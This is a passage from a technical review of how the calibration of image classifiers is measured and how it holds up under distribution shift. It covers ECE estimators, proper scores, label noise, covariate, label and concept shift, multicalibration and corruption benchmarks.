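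The bias depends on how confidences are distributed, which recalibration changes, so it can differ between recalibration methods and distort comparisons of them. Roelofs and colleagues proposed adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This reduced the bias in their simulations, and for three of ten real networks it changed which of three recalibration methods came out best. The method assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, which they do not expect to hold on all shifted data.

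### Estimates that do without bins

Any estimator of ECE is limited because tiny changes in confidence can change the exact ECE greatly. A classifier that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an exact ECE of zero. If its confidence rose to 80.001% on the images it gets right and fell to 79.999% on the others, the exact ECE would jump to 32 points, because every prediction at 80.001% would be right and every one at 79.999% would be wrong. No user would notice the change, and a binned estimate would stay near zero if both values fell in the same bin.

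*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a theorem showing that, because of cases like this, no method can estimate the exact error well for every possible classifier, however many images it uses. Estimating the error well therefore requires assuming that accuracy doesn't change wildly between nearly equal confidences. Real image classifiers seem to satisfy this assumption. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared binned ECE with a version smoothed to remove the jumps and found that the two were close.

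Chatterjee and Barber's own measure applies to questions with two outcomes, such as whether the top class is right. It sorts the predictions by probability, multiplies the errors of each neighbouring pair and averages the products:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)}\bigr)$$

The $i$-th smallest predicted probability is $Z_{(i)}$, and $Y_{(i)}$ is 1 if that prediction came true and 0 if not. For two neighbouring predictions of 80%, the product $(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)})(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)})$ is 0.04 if both come true, −0.16 if one does and 0.64 if neither does. These products average zero if such predictions come true 80% of the time, and 0.01, the square of the 10-point gap, if they come true only 70% of the time.

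The chance errors of two different images are independent, so they cancel on average, and the expected result never exceeds the true squared error. In tests on synthetic data and on the sentiment of product reviews, the measure came closer to the true error than binning did. Individual results still vary by chance. On 50,000 images with confidences like those of the ResNet-152, the typical variation would be about 0.0005, the squared error of a classifier that is off by about 2 points everywhere, so the measure could not confirm an ECE of 0.4 points on ImageNet.

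Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, treat calibration error as the loss that the best possible recalibration would remove. For a proper scoring rule $\ell$ and a classifier $f$,

$$\text{CE}(f) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(X), Y)\bigr] - \min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)\bigr],$$

where $g$ can be any function that turns one list of probabilities into another. If the classifier is calibrated in the full sense, no $g$ improves its expected score, and the difference is zero.

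Nobody can find the best $g$ from a finite sample, but a $g$ fitted on one part of the data and scored on another removes, on average, no more loss than the best one would. The estimate therefore does not exceed the true error on average, although a single estimate can exceed it by chance. Berta and colleagues divide the test data into five parts, fit $g$ on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored once. Their $g$ starts from temperature scaling and adds corrections from decision trees.

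They also extended the method to the absolute gaps used in ECE, for which $g$ only has to get the direction of the error right. Suppose $g$ predicts that a group of answers given with 80% confidence is overconfident, and 74% of those answers are right in the held-out data. The group then contributes 6 points. If $g$ had predicted the wrong direction, the group would have contributed −6. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

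The test of V-ECE used 344 classifiers for tabular data, with new labels drawn from a fitted model so that the true error was known. For absolute gaps, V-ECE typically recovered 84% of the error with two classes and 72% with 3 to 26 classes. In the multi-class tests it overestimated the error in only 5% to 10% of cases, while the existing kernel-based estimator did so in 99%. For squared gaps it recovered only about a third of the error, so a low result does not establish that the error is low. With two classes, ordinary bins of equal size estimated the absolute gap about as accurately as V-ECE. Estimating top-class ECE on ImageNet is also a two-class problem, because the top prediction is either right or wrong, so V-ECE may add little there. It could add more for the full list of probabilities, but no one has shown that it works with 1,000 classes.

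### A useless classifier with almost no calibration error

A classifier can have an ECE of exactly zero and still report confidences that are not useful. If a classifier is right on 85% of images and every confidence is replaced with 85%, it satisfies the top-class definition of calibration, but its confidence no longer separates easy images from hard ones. A hospital that used such a classifier to decide which scans to refer to a doctor would refer all of them if its confidence threshold were above 85%, and none if it were lower.

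In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the accuracy of a widely downloaded ImageNet vision transformer on 10,000 calibration images. They then used that accuracy as the confidence for each of 40,000 test images and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
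|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 85.1% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.8% | 4.5 | Infinite | 0.241 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1 | Infinite | 0.272 |
| Always stating the average accuracy | 85.1% | 0.2 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The trivial method had by far the lowest ECE and changed no answers, so it would rank first in a paper that reported only ECE and accuracy. Its remaining ECE of 0.2 points is the difference in accuracy between the calibration and test images. Both proper scoring rules reveal flaws in this method, as well as in isotonic regression and histogram binning, which gave some correct classes a probability of zero. Results were similar for several other popular models.

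No one would seriously propose the trivial method, but Chidambaram and Ge warn that a subtler method could do much the same thing while varying the other probabilities enough to look informative. They found that many influential papers, including Wen and colleagues' work on ensembles, report mainly ECE and accuracy, though they do not dispute those papers' findings. The order-preserving curves that Zhan and Shen tested lowered the negative log-likelihood as well as the ECE, so they do not have this flaw.

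### The dispute over the Brier score

These results favour reporting a proper score such as the Brier score. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside objected in their *Pragmatic AI Safety* post that this score also reflects accuracy, because their series looks for safety research that does not also make AI systems more capable. If researchers judged calibration by the Brier score, they could report progress on safety when they had only built a more accurate classifier.

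The table supports part of this complaint. Temperature scaling removed nearly three quarters of the ECE but lowered the Brier score by only 3%. Someone comparing networks by Brier score could easily miss a change that small, since a small difference in accuracy would outweigh it.

The complaint is much weaker when the network stays the same. Temperature scaling is reversible, so two images get the same list of probabilities after it only if they did before. It therefore cannot change refinement, the part of the score that reflects how well the classifier separates easy cases from hard ones, so the whole drop from 0.227 to 0.220 is a reduction in calibration error. The trivial method isn't reversible, and it worsens refinement far more than it improves calibration.

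Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score together with the calibration part of that same score. For the Brier score, the calibration part is a squared version of ECE, and they prove that no version with another exponent corresponds to a proper score of the usual kind. They also propose a reliability diagram with a band around the curve, whose width shows the part of the score that calibration does not explain, and a plot of how often each confidence occurs. Reporting the total score and its calibration part answers both objections, since the total reveals an uninformative classifier and the calibration part doesn't improve merely because accuracy does.

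The Brier score has to cover all the classes for this to work. Some researchers calculate it only for whether the top class is right. A classifier that is always wrong but has a confidence just above 0.1% then gets a nearly perfect score, because its confidence is close to its accuracy of zero. Its Brier score over all 1,000 classes is about 1, as bad as that of a classifier that gives every class the same probability.

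### Top class, single classes and all 1,000 probabilities

ECE also leaves out almost all of the probabilities that an ImageNet classifier produces. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* describes top-class calibration as the weakest of the usual definitions and full calibration as notoriously hard to estimate. Class-wise calibration falls between them and compares the probability of each class with how often that class occurs. Chidambaram and Ge proved, for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, that the top-class error can't exceed the full error. A high ECE is therefore a sign of poor full calibration, but a low ECE doesn't limit how large the full error can be.

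Class-wise errors are hard to interpret with 1,000 classes. Each image's probabilities add up to 100%, so the average probability is 0.1%, and a class-wise ECE averaged over the classes can't exceed 0.2 points. Zhan and Shen reported 0.024 points after temperature scaling, which comes to 24 points when summed over the classes. Their own method reduced the top-class ECE to 0.4 points but left a summed class-wise ECE of 23 points. Chance could account for much of this error, since they had only about 25 test images per class.

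The definition of calibration error can also change which method looks best. In *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (2020), a new binning method had the lowest class-wise ECE on ImageNet but only matched an existing method on top-class ECE.

Correcting the probabilities for all classes is harder still. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) reports that Dirichlet calibration had reasonable accuracy but poor negative log-likelihood on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, probably because it has many parameters. It also reports that the original code did no better.

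*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) tests a more modest goal. People who act on a classifier's probabilities can use them to estimate the loss from their decisions, and the method tries to make this expected loss match the actual loss. The researchers recalibrated on 40,000 ImageNet images and tested on 10,000 others with 500 randomly generated loss functions. With 1,000 classes, the method still narrowed the gap between expected and actual loss, though by less than on a smaller task. Its performance declined less than Dirichlet calibration's as the number of classes grew.

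### How far the measures agree

Different measures of calibration may not rank networks in the same order. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (ICLR 2024), Tao, Zhu and colleagues compared seven measures on 6,466 small convolutional designs. They trained each design on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes, which they call simply "ImageNet".

ECE ranked the networks much as most other measures did, including the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The class-wise measures agreed less well. One of them, which uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, was negatively correlated with the others on the ImageNet variant. Tao and colleagues suspect that the binning caused this. Nearly all class probabilities are close to zero, so most of the bins cover only very low values, while the few high probabilities share a single wide bin.

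This agreement is less reassuring for recalibrated networks. After temperature scaling, the measured ECE doubled at 100 bins and was five times as high at 500, and the rankings at 100 and 500 bins had almost nothing in common. This is because noise makes up more of the measured error once temperature scaling has removed most of the real error, as Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations. On CIFAR-10, networks' ranks before and after temperature scaling were also almost uncorrelated. The published differences between good recalibration methods lie in the range where the measures are least reliable.

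### What counts as a right answer

All of these measures assume that the labels are correct. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the validation labels are wrong, compared with about 0.3% in the ImageNet organisers' check. At the 6% rate, a classifier that identified every object correctly would match about 94% of the labels, and recalibration would lower its average confidence to 94%. Its ECE would then be close to zero, even though it would be underconfident by about 6 percentage points about what the pictures show. Randomly splitting the images into calibration and test sets can't reveal this, because both sets contain the same kinds of labelling error.

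Images with several objects cause a similar problem. If half of all photographs showing a keyboard and a mouse are labelled "keyboard", a calibrated classifier should answer "keyboard" with 50% confidence. But someone who accepts either object would consider that answer right nearly every time. The confidence partly measures how the organisers chose labels, so a user with different standards can't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

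People can also disagree about what a single object is. If 60% of annotators call a blurry animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, a majority vote records "cat". A classifier that gives "cat" 100% on all such images is calibrated against the majority labels, but its probabilities don't reflect the disagreement. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, measured this effect by fitting one temperature to single labels and another to the distribution of human answers, then scoring how closely each one's probabilities matched the human distribution on other examples.

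For three ResNets on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 51 people, the temperature fitted to single labels gave a Brier score about 0.003 worse than the temperature that best matched people's labels. The average difference was 0.079 for three language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 100 human judgements per example. The temperature that best matched people was about 1.3 times the single-label temperature for images, and 2.2 to 3.5 times for language.

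The language average includes a collection on which the models were right only 50% to 53% of the time, and Dogah treats some of the results there as inconclusive. On the other collection the difference was 0.045 to 0.053, still far larger than for images. But the sentence pairs came from a dataset built to contain ambiguous examples, so they overstate how much people disagree about ordinary ones. Dogah also fitted the two temperatures on different examples and with different scoring rules, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

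CIFAR-10 has ten easily distinguished classes, such as ships and frogs, while ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog and many photographs with more than one object. The gap on ImageNet could well be larger than 0.003 for these reasons, but Dogah did not test this.

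## Theory: why calibration on one distribution does not guarantee it on another

Even with perfect labels and unlimited test images, a classifier can be calibrated on one collection and overconfident on another.

Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to all its answers on two groups of images. It is right on 95% of the easy images and 65% of the hard ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. If 80% of a user's images are hard, its accuracy is

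$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.71,$$

and it is overconfident by 9 points. With 80% easy images, it would be right 89% of the time and underconfident by 9 points.

Fitting a function of the confidence on the original mix cannot reveal this problem, because the function receives 80% for every one of these images and must return the same number for all of them. On the original mix the best number is 80%, and a larger calibration set from that mix would only confirm it. A function of all the logits could treat the two groups differently only if their logits differ in a way the confidence doesn't capture.

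### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, measured how much variation of this kind ImageNet networks have. Let $S$ be the confidence in an answer, $C$ the accuracy among all images that receive that confidence, and $Q$ the chance that the answer is right for the particular image. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared penalty splits into three parts:

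$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)].$$

The term with $S-C$ is the calibration error, and the other two terms add up to the refinement. Of those two, the term with $C-Q$ is the grouping loss, and the remaining term is uncertainty that no classifier could remove. On the equal mix of easy and hard images, the calibration error is zero, the grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$, and the remaining term is 0.1375.

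Grouping loss limits how much a change in the mix of images can hurt calibration. Let $w$ be the ratio of an image's frequency in the new collection to its frequency in the old one, scaled to average 1 among old images with the same confidence. If $Q$ stays the same for each image, the accuracy at that confidence changes by the covariance of $w$ and $Q$, whose size can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. In the example, $w$ is 0.4 for easy images and 1.6 for hard ones, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The standard deviation of $Q$ is 0.15, so the product is 0.09, which equals the 9 points of overconfidence.

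Nobody can observe $Q$ directly, because each image has only one label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore estimated a lower bound. They sorted predictions into 15 confidence bins and used a decision tree to divide the images in each bin by the network's activations in the layer before the logits. They fit the tree on half of the images, compared the resulting groups' accuracies on the other half, and corrected for chance and for the width of the bins.

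They did this for 15 networks. The table shows five of them before and after isotonic regression, tested on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error: before | Calibration error: after | Grouping loss: before | Grouping loss: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
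| Wide ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.4% | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The recalibration used labels from ImageNet-R itself, and most users would not have labels for their own images. It removed the calibration error but left the grouping loss almost unchanged. A reversible correction can't change grouping loss or refinement. For ConvNeXt, a grouping loss of 0.039 means that the chance of a right answer typically differed from the recalibrated confidence by about 20 percentage points. The model was strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others.

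The differences depended partly on the kind of picture. At the same confidence, answers were right more often than average on sketches and less often on tattoos, cartoons and embroidery. Someone who recalibrated a classifier on all of ImageNet-R and then used it mostly on tattoos would probably get overconfident answers.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues saw similar effects on severely corrupted images. Snow alone produced more grouping loss than a random mix of 19 corruptions, perhaps because the effects of different corruptions partly cancel. On ordinary ImageNet validation images, they found no substantial grouping loss for any network. Their method can miss some grouping loss, and the maximum possible loss falls from 0.25 at 50% confidence to 0.0475 at 95%. Still, the result suggests that changing the mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs would harm calibration less than adding kinds of images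 that are rare or absent in the validation set.

### Covariate shift: the images change

In covariate shift, the images change but the probability of each label for any given image stays the same:

$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \neq p_{\text{old}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

The easy and hard images are an example, since only their proportions changed.

A classifier can stay calibrated under covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved that calibration carries over if and only if the inputs at each confidence level have the same average probability of each label in the old and new data. In their example, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in the old data and on 0.5 in the new. The confidence and the true probability both depend only on an input's distance from zero, so the shift doesn't change the accuracy at each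 confidence level. Earlier researchers mostly tried to make the whole old distribution resemble the new one, which calibration doesn't require.

The standard remedy is importance weighting. It gives each labelled old example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

known as the density ratio. An easy image gets a weight of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and a hard one 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The weighted accuracy on the old test set is then 71%, the same as the accuracy on the new images. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give the general result: under covariate shift, the weighted average of any loss on the old data equals its expected value on the new data. Minimising the weighted loss therefore fits the recalibration function to the new images without using a single new label.

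This requires old examples of everything that occurs in the new data. If the calibration set has no cartoons, the weight for a cartoon would be infinite, and no weighting of photographs can show how often the classifier is right about cartoons. Rare examples cause trouble too. Suppose 1% of 5,000 calibration images are hard, compared with 80% of the new images. The 50 hard images then get a weight of 80 each and decide almost everything. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size,

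$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which here is only 78 images.

Afrin and Shihab encountered the overlap problem with language models that grade other models' answers. They fitted a recalibration function on one kind of task, such as arithmetic, and applied it to another, such as summarisation. In a simulated shift with enough overlap, weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, but on the real tasks the average score was 0.362 with or without weighting. A program could tell the two tasks apart almost perfectly from the wording of the questions, so hardly any old questions resembled the new ones. A different way of describing the questions might have revealed more overlap, but ImageNet photographs and cartoons are probably just as easy to separate.

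### Label shift: the class frequencies change

Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but the distribution of images within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same.

Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. In a hospital where half the patients are ill, 80% of those with a shadow are ill, so a calibrated model assigns them an 80% probability of illness. In another hospital, only 10% of patients are ill. Of 1,000 patients there, 80 of the 100 ill ones and 180 of the 900 healthy ones have a shadow. Only 80 of the 260 patients with a shadow, or 31%, are ill.

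The correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to one:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k\, r_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j\, r_j}, \qquad r_k = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y=k)}{p_{\text{old}}(y=k)}.$$

Here $r$ is 0.2 for illness and 1.8 for health, so the probability of illness falls from 80% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because with two classes it never moves a probability from above 50% to below it.

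Label shift affects almost anyone who uses an ImageNet classifier. The validation set has 50 images of each class, while a user's photographs may include hundreds of tabby cats and no Norwich terriers.

We can sometimes find the new frequencies without new labels. If 26% of the patients in the second hospital have a shadow and a share $\pi$ of them are ill, then $0.8\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.26$, so $\pi$ is 10%. With many classes, the same calculation uses how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, used the ratios $r_k$ to weight labelled old examples and so estimate the calibration error on the new data.

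The correction also needs good probabilities to start from. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before their outputs are used this way. The formula uses the probabilities of all the classes, so top-class calibration isn't enough. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) adapts recalibration by binning to label shift. It gives guarantees for two classes that extend to class-wise calibration when there are more, but leaves calibration under the full definition as an open problem.

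#### One set of data, two explanations

The drop from 50% to 26% in scans with a shadow also fits covariate shift. In that case a patient with a shadow still has an 80% chance of being ill, and the 26% only means that fewer such patients came in. The two explanations give very different answers:

| Type of shift | Patients with a shadow | Share of those who are ill | Share of all patients who are ill |
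|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 26% | 80% | 36% |
| Label shift | 26% | 31% | 10% |

The labelled scans from the first hospital and the unlabelled scans from the second are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which correction is right. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) constructed a similar example from two overlapping bell curves. They proved that if a method correctly estimates a classifier's error under one of these two kinds of shift, it gets the error wrong under the other.

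A correction that assumes the wrong kind of shift can make a model's confidences worse. When Afrin and Shihab simulated label shift for their language-model graders, a correction that estimated the new label frequencies lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Between real tasks, the same correction gave a higher Brier score than the unadjusted confidences in 49% of cases, and the average score was also higher.

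### Concept shift: the right answer changes

In concept shift, the correct label for the same image can change, so $p(y \mid x)$ changes. For example, a hospital may lower its threshold for calling a finding a disease, or a company may label every photograph of a desk "mouse" where the ImageNet labels were split between "mouse" and "keyboard". Dogah's comparison of single labels with the full range of human answers is a related case, because it changed only the standard for a right answer and kept the same examples. The earlier studies of calibration under shift that Dogah reviews did not examine such changes.

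Concept shift can also happen when the label definitions stay the same. Suppose older patients are more likely to be ill, and the model's input includes the scan but not the patient's age. If a new hospital has older patients, the chance of illness given the same scan is higher there. If age were also an input, this would be covariate shift.

Concept shift can ruin calibration without changing accuracy. Afrin and Shihab describe a model that gives half of its answers 25% confidence and the other half 75%. If those answers are right 25% and 75% of the time, its calibration error is zero. If the two accuracies are swapped, every confidence is off by 50 percentage points, but overall accuracy is still 50%. Weighting the old examples can't fix this because their labels follow the old rule. When Afrin and Shihab simulated such a reversal, the Brier score stayed at about 0.31 even with the exact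 weights.

### Images from unknown classes

An ImageNet classifier must assign every photograph to one of 1,000 classes. Many photographs show something outside those classes, and for these the classifier's answer is always wrong.

Suppose 20% of a user's images belong to unknown classes and get an average confidence of 50%. On the other 80%, the classifier is calibrated, with an average confidence and accuracy of 85%. Over all the images, the average confidence is

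$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.78,$$

while the accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.85 = 0.68$. The classifier is overconfident by 10 points, which is the share of unknown images multiplied by the average confidence on them.

Calibration error on images from classes outside the training set would disappear if the classifier's confidence on them were zero, but a softmax can't produce that. The probabilities of $K$ classes add up to one, so the largest is at least $1/K$. With 1,000 classes this minimum is only 0.1%, though getting near it is difficult in practice. With two classes it is 50%. If a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs and 60% of its test images show foxes, it can be right on at most 40% of the images. Its confidence is always at least 50%, so its ECE is at least 10 points at any temperature.

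A recalibration function that can go below this minimum still depends on the share of unknown images. If they make up a share $v$ of the answers at confidence $c$, and the classifier is calibrated on the rest, the accuracy at that confidence is $(1-v)c$. This correction could be fitted on labelled images from the new source, but it would be wrong once $v$ changed. The label-shift formula doesn't help either, because an unknown class has an old frequency of zero and the classifier gives no probability for it.

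### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Users often have many new images but no labels for them. Without assumptions about the shift, no method can guarantee calibration from those images and the old labelled data. Afrin and Shihab prove this by imagining two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new unlabelled inputs, which for simplicity are all identical to one another. The model's answers on the new inputs are right 25% of the time in one world and 75% of the time in the other.

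Any recalibration method receives the same data in both worlds, so it has to return the same confidence. A confidence of 25% is correct in one world and off by 50 points in the other, while 50% is off by 25 points in both. Any confidence the method returns is off by at least 25 points in at least one world. More unlabelled data or a more sophisticated method wouldn't help.

The argument still applies under covariate shift, which rules out concept shift. If the new inputs never occurred in the old data, the old labels give no information about theirs, so both worlds remain possible. Garg and colleagues proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data can be determined if and only if the assumptions leave only one possibility for $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$. Estimating the accuracy of every possible classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best one.

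Predicting a set of classes instead of a single class doesn't avoid the problem. Conformal prediction returns a set that contains the right class with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that if this guarantee must hold without new labels or assumptions about the shift, the sets must in the worst case contain at least 90% of all classes on average, which for ImageNet is at least 900 classes per photograph.

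A few labels from the new data can distinguish the two worlds. If someone checks 16 of the new answers, about 4 will be right in one world and about 12 in the other. In the less accurate world, 8 or more would be right less than 3% of the time. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly concludes that unlabelled inputs can show that the images have changed, but that finding the right prediction-set threshold for each class requires labels from the new data. Setting separate thresholds for 1,000 classes would take far more than 16 labels.

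Labels can be essential even when the shift has a very simple form. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studied networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite each other. In a simplified version with two classes, the confidence is $\sigma(t)$ and the accuracy after a shift is $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

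and $\kappa$ is a single number that describes the effect of the shift. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, an answer with 88% confidence is right 73% of the time, and a temperature of $1/\kappa$, here 2, corrects every confidence level at once. Finding $\kappa$ requires knowing the accuracy on the new data. On five real datasets, one temperature restored calibration when Bahi used the true accuracy, but estimates of the accuracy from unlabelled data were too unreliable.

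### Multicalibration

Some guarantees do hold, under assumptions about how the data can change. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of many specified groups as well as overall. The motivation was fairness. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which would be calibrated on average but would hurt the members who could easily repay.

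For a question with two outcomes, the condition is that for every group in the collection,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0,$$

where $f(X)$ is the predicted probability and $h(X)$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The classifier at the start of this section fails if the easy images are a group, because they get 80% confidence and are right 95% of the time. A version that gave 95% to the easy images and 65% to the hard ones would pass, and it would stay calibrated for any mix of the two.

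The function $h$ can also be a weight, taking values between or above these. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) recount a result by Michael Kim and others that the model stays calibrated on the new data if one of the functions $h$ is the density ratio $w$ between the new and old data. This is because, under covariate shift, the average error at a given confidence in the new data is proportional to the average of $(Y - f(X))\,w(X)$ at that confidence in the old data, and the condition makes this average zero for $h = w$.

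Importance weighting needs a sample of the new inputs to estimate the density ratio. Multicalibration doesn't need one, as *HappyMap* (2023) points out, because it prepares the model in advance for a collection of possible ratios. In *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), the guarantee for the new data depends on how closely one of these ratios matches the real one. For example, groups based on lighting and breed protect against a change in the proportion of night photographs or terriers, but not necessarily against a new camera.

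A model can be calibrated on each of two groups but not on their overlap. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photos of dogs by day, dogs by night, cats by day and cats by night. A model could be 10 points overconfident on dogs by day and cats by night, and 10 points underconfident on dogs by night and cats by day. If all these errors occur at the same confidence, they cancel, and the model is calibrated on dogs, on cats, by day and by night. Yet it would be 10 points underconfident for someone who photographs only dogs at night. To cover this case, the collection of groups would have to include dogs at night as a separate group.

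Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that calibration on every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. They therefore consider only reasonably large groups that a simple rule can identify from the inputs. Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts predictions that are off on average within a group. In their basic analysis, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it grows steeply as the smallest group shrinks. Covering rare kinds of images therefore takes many more examples, and a shift may make those images common.

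Wu and colleagues extended the idea to concept shift by letting $h$ depend on the label as well as the input. If the collection includes the ratio between the new and old joint distributions of inputs and labels, the model stays calibrated after the shift. But someone has to specify in advance how the labels might change, and if the collection is too rich, no model can satisfy its requirements. For example, if $h$ can be the label itself, the model would have to predict every outcome perfectly, which is impossible when the labels contain any randomness.

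### Calibration across several training domains

It may be easier to collect data from several sources than to list the relevant groups. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that gives patients from two hospitals a 90% probability of illness. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in the other 95%. If half of the patients come from each hospital, the model is calibrated on the combined data, but the difference suggests that it relies on something that varies between hospitals, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays.

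If a model is calibrated in each of two hospitals separately, it is also calibrated on any mixture of their patients. For example, if 90% of the patients given a 90% probability of illness are ill in each hospital, the same is true of the combined patients, however many come from each. This does not guarantee calibration in a third hospital whose data aren't a mixture of the first two.

Wald and colleagues proved a stronger result for linear classifiers with normally distributed features. Some of the features are spurious, meaning that their relation to the illness varies between hospitals. If the classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many hospitals as there are spurious features (for example, 21 hospitals for ten spurious features), and the hospitals differ enough from one another, it must give the spurious features zero weight. It is then calibrated in every other hospital of the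 same kind.

The proof also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the hospital has no direct effect on who is ill. An image network is not linear, and nobody knows how many spurious features it uses. ImageNet also isn't divided into domains, so researchers would first have to sort its photographs into sources that differ in the ways the proof requires.

### How large is the error in practice?

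None of these results gives the size of a real shift. In the example of easy and hard images, a user's accuracy at 80% confidence can be anywhere from 65% to 95%, depending on how many of the images are hard. The impossibility argument allows larger errors, but it describes the worst case without establishing how often similar cases occur. Some shifts leave calibration intact, as in the mirror-image example, and others improve it, as with the underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues tested.

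Theory can identify what to measure: how the mix of images has changed, how much accuracy varies among images with the same confidence, and whether the labels still follow the same rule. These have to be measured on new data. For example, no theorem predicted how much accuracy classifiers would lose on ImageNet-V2.

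## Controlled tests on kinds of images the model has not met

The standard early test of calibration under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and applied 16 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five levels of severity. They compared a plain network with several methods meant to make confidence more reliable, including temperature scaling and an ensemble of ten networks. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout is normally used only in training, but they kept it on at test time and averaged the probabilities from 128 runs. Another version, which needed less computation, used dropout only just before the last layer. The last method replaced each weight in the final layer with a range of plausible values.

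The table shows the ECE in percentage points across the 80 corrupted test sets. A quarter of the test sets had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one above the upper quartile.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Range of weights in the last layer | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
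| Dropout before the last layer | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Dropout | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but its ECE still rose steeply as the images became more corrupted. The ensemble stayed much better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come merely from its size. An ensemble of five networks achieved most of the gain. Dropout's low ECE is less impressive because its median Brier score on ImageNet was slightly worse than the plain network's (0.754 against 0.733).

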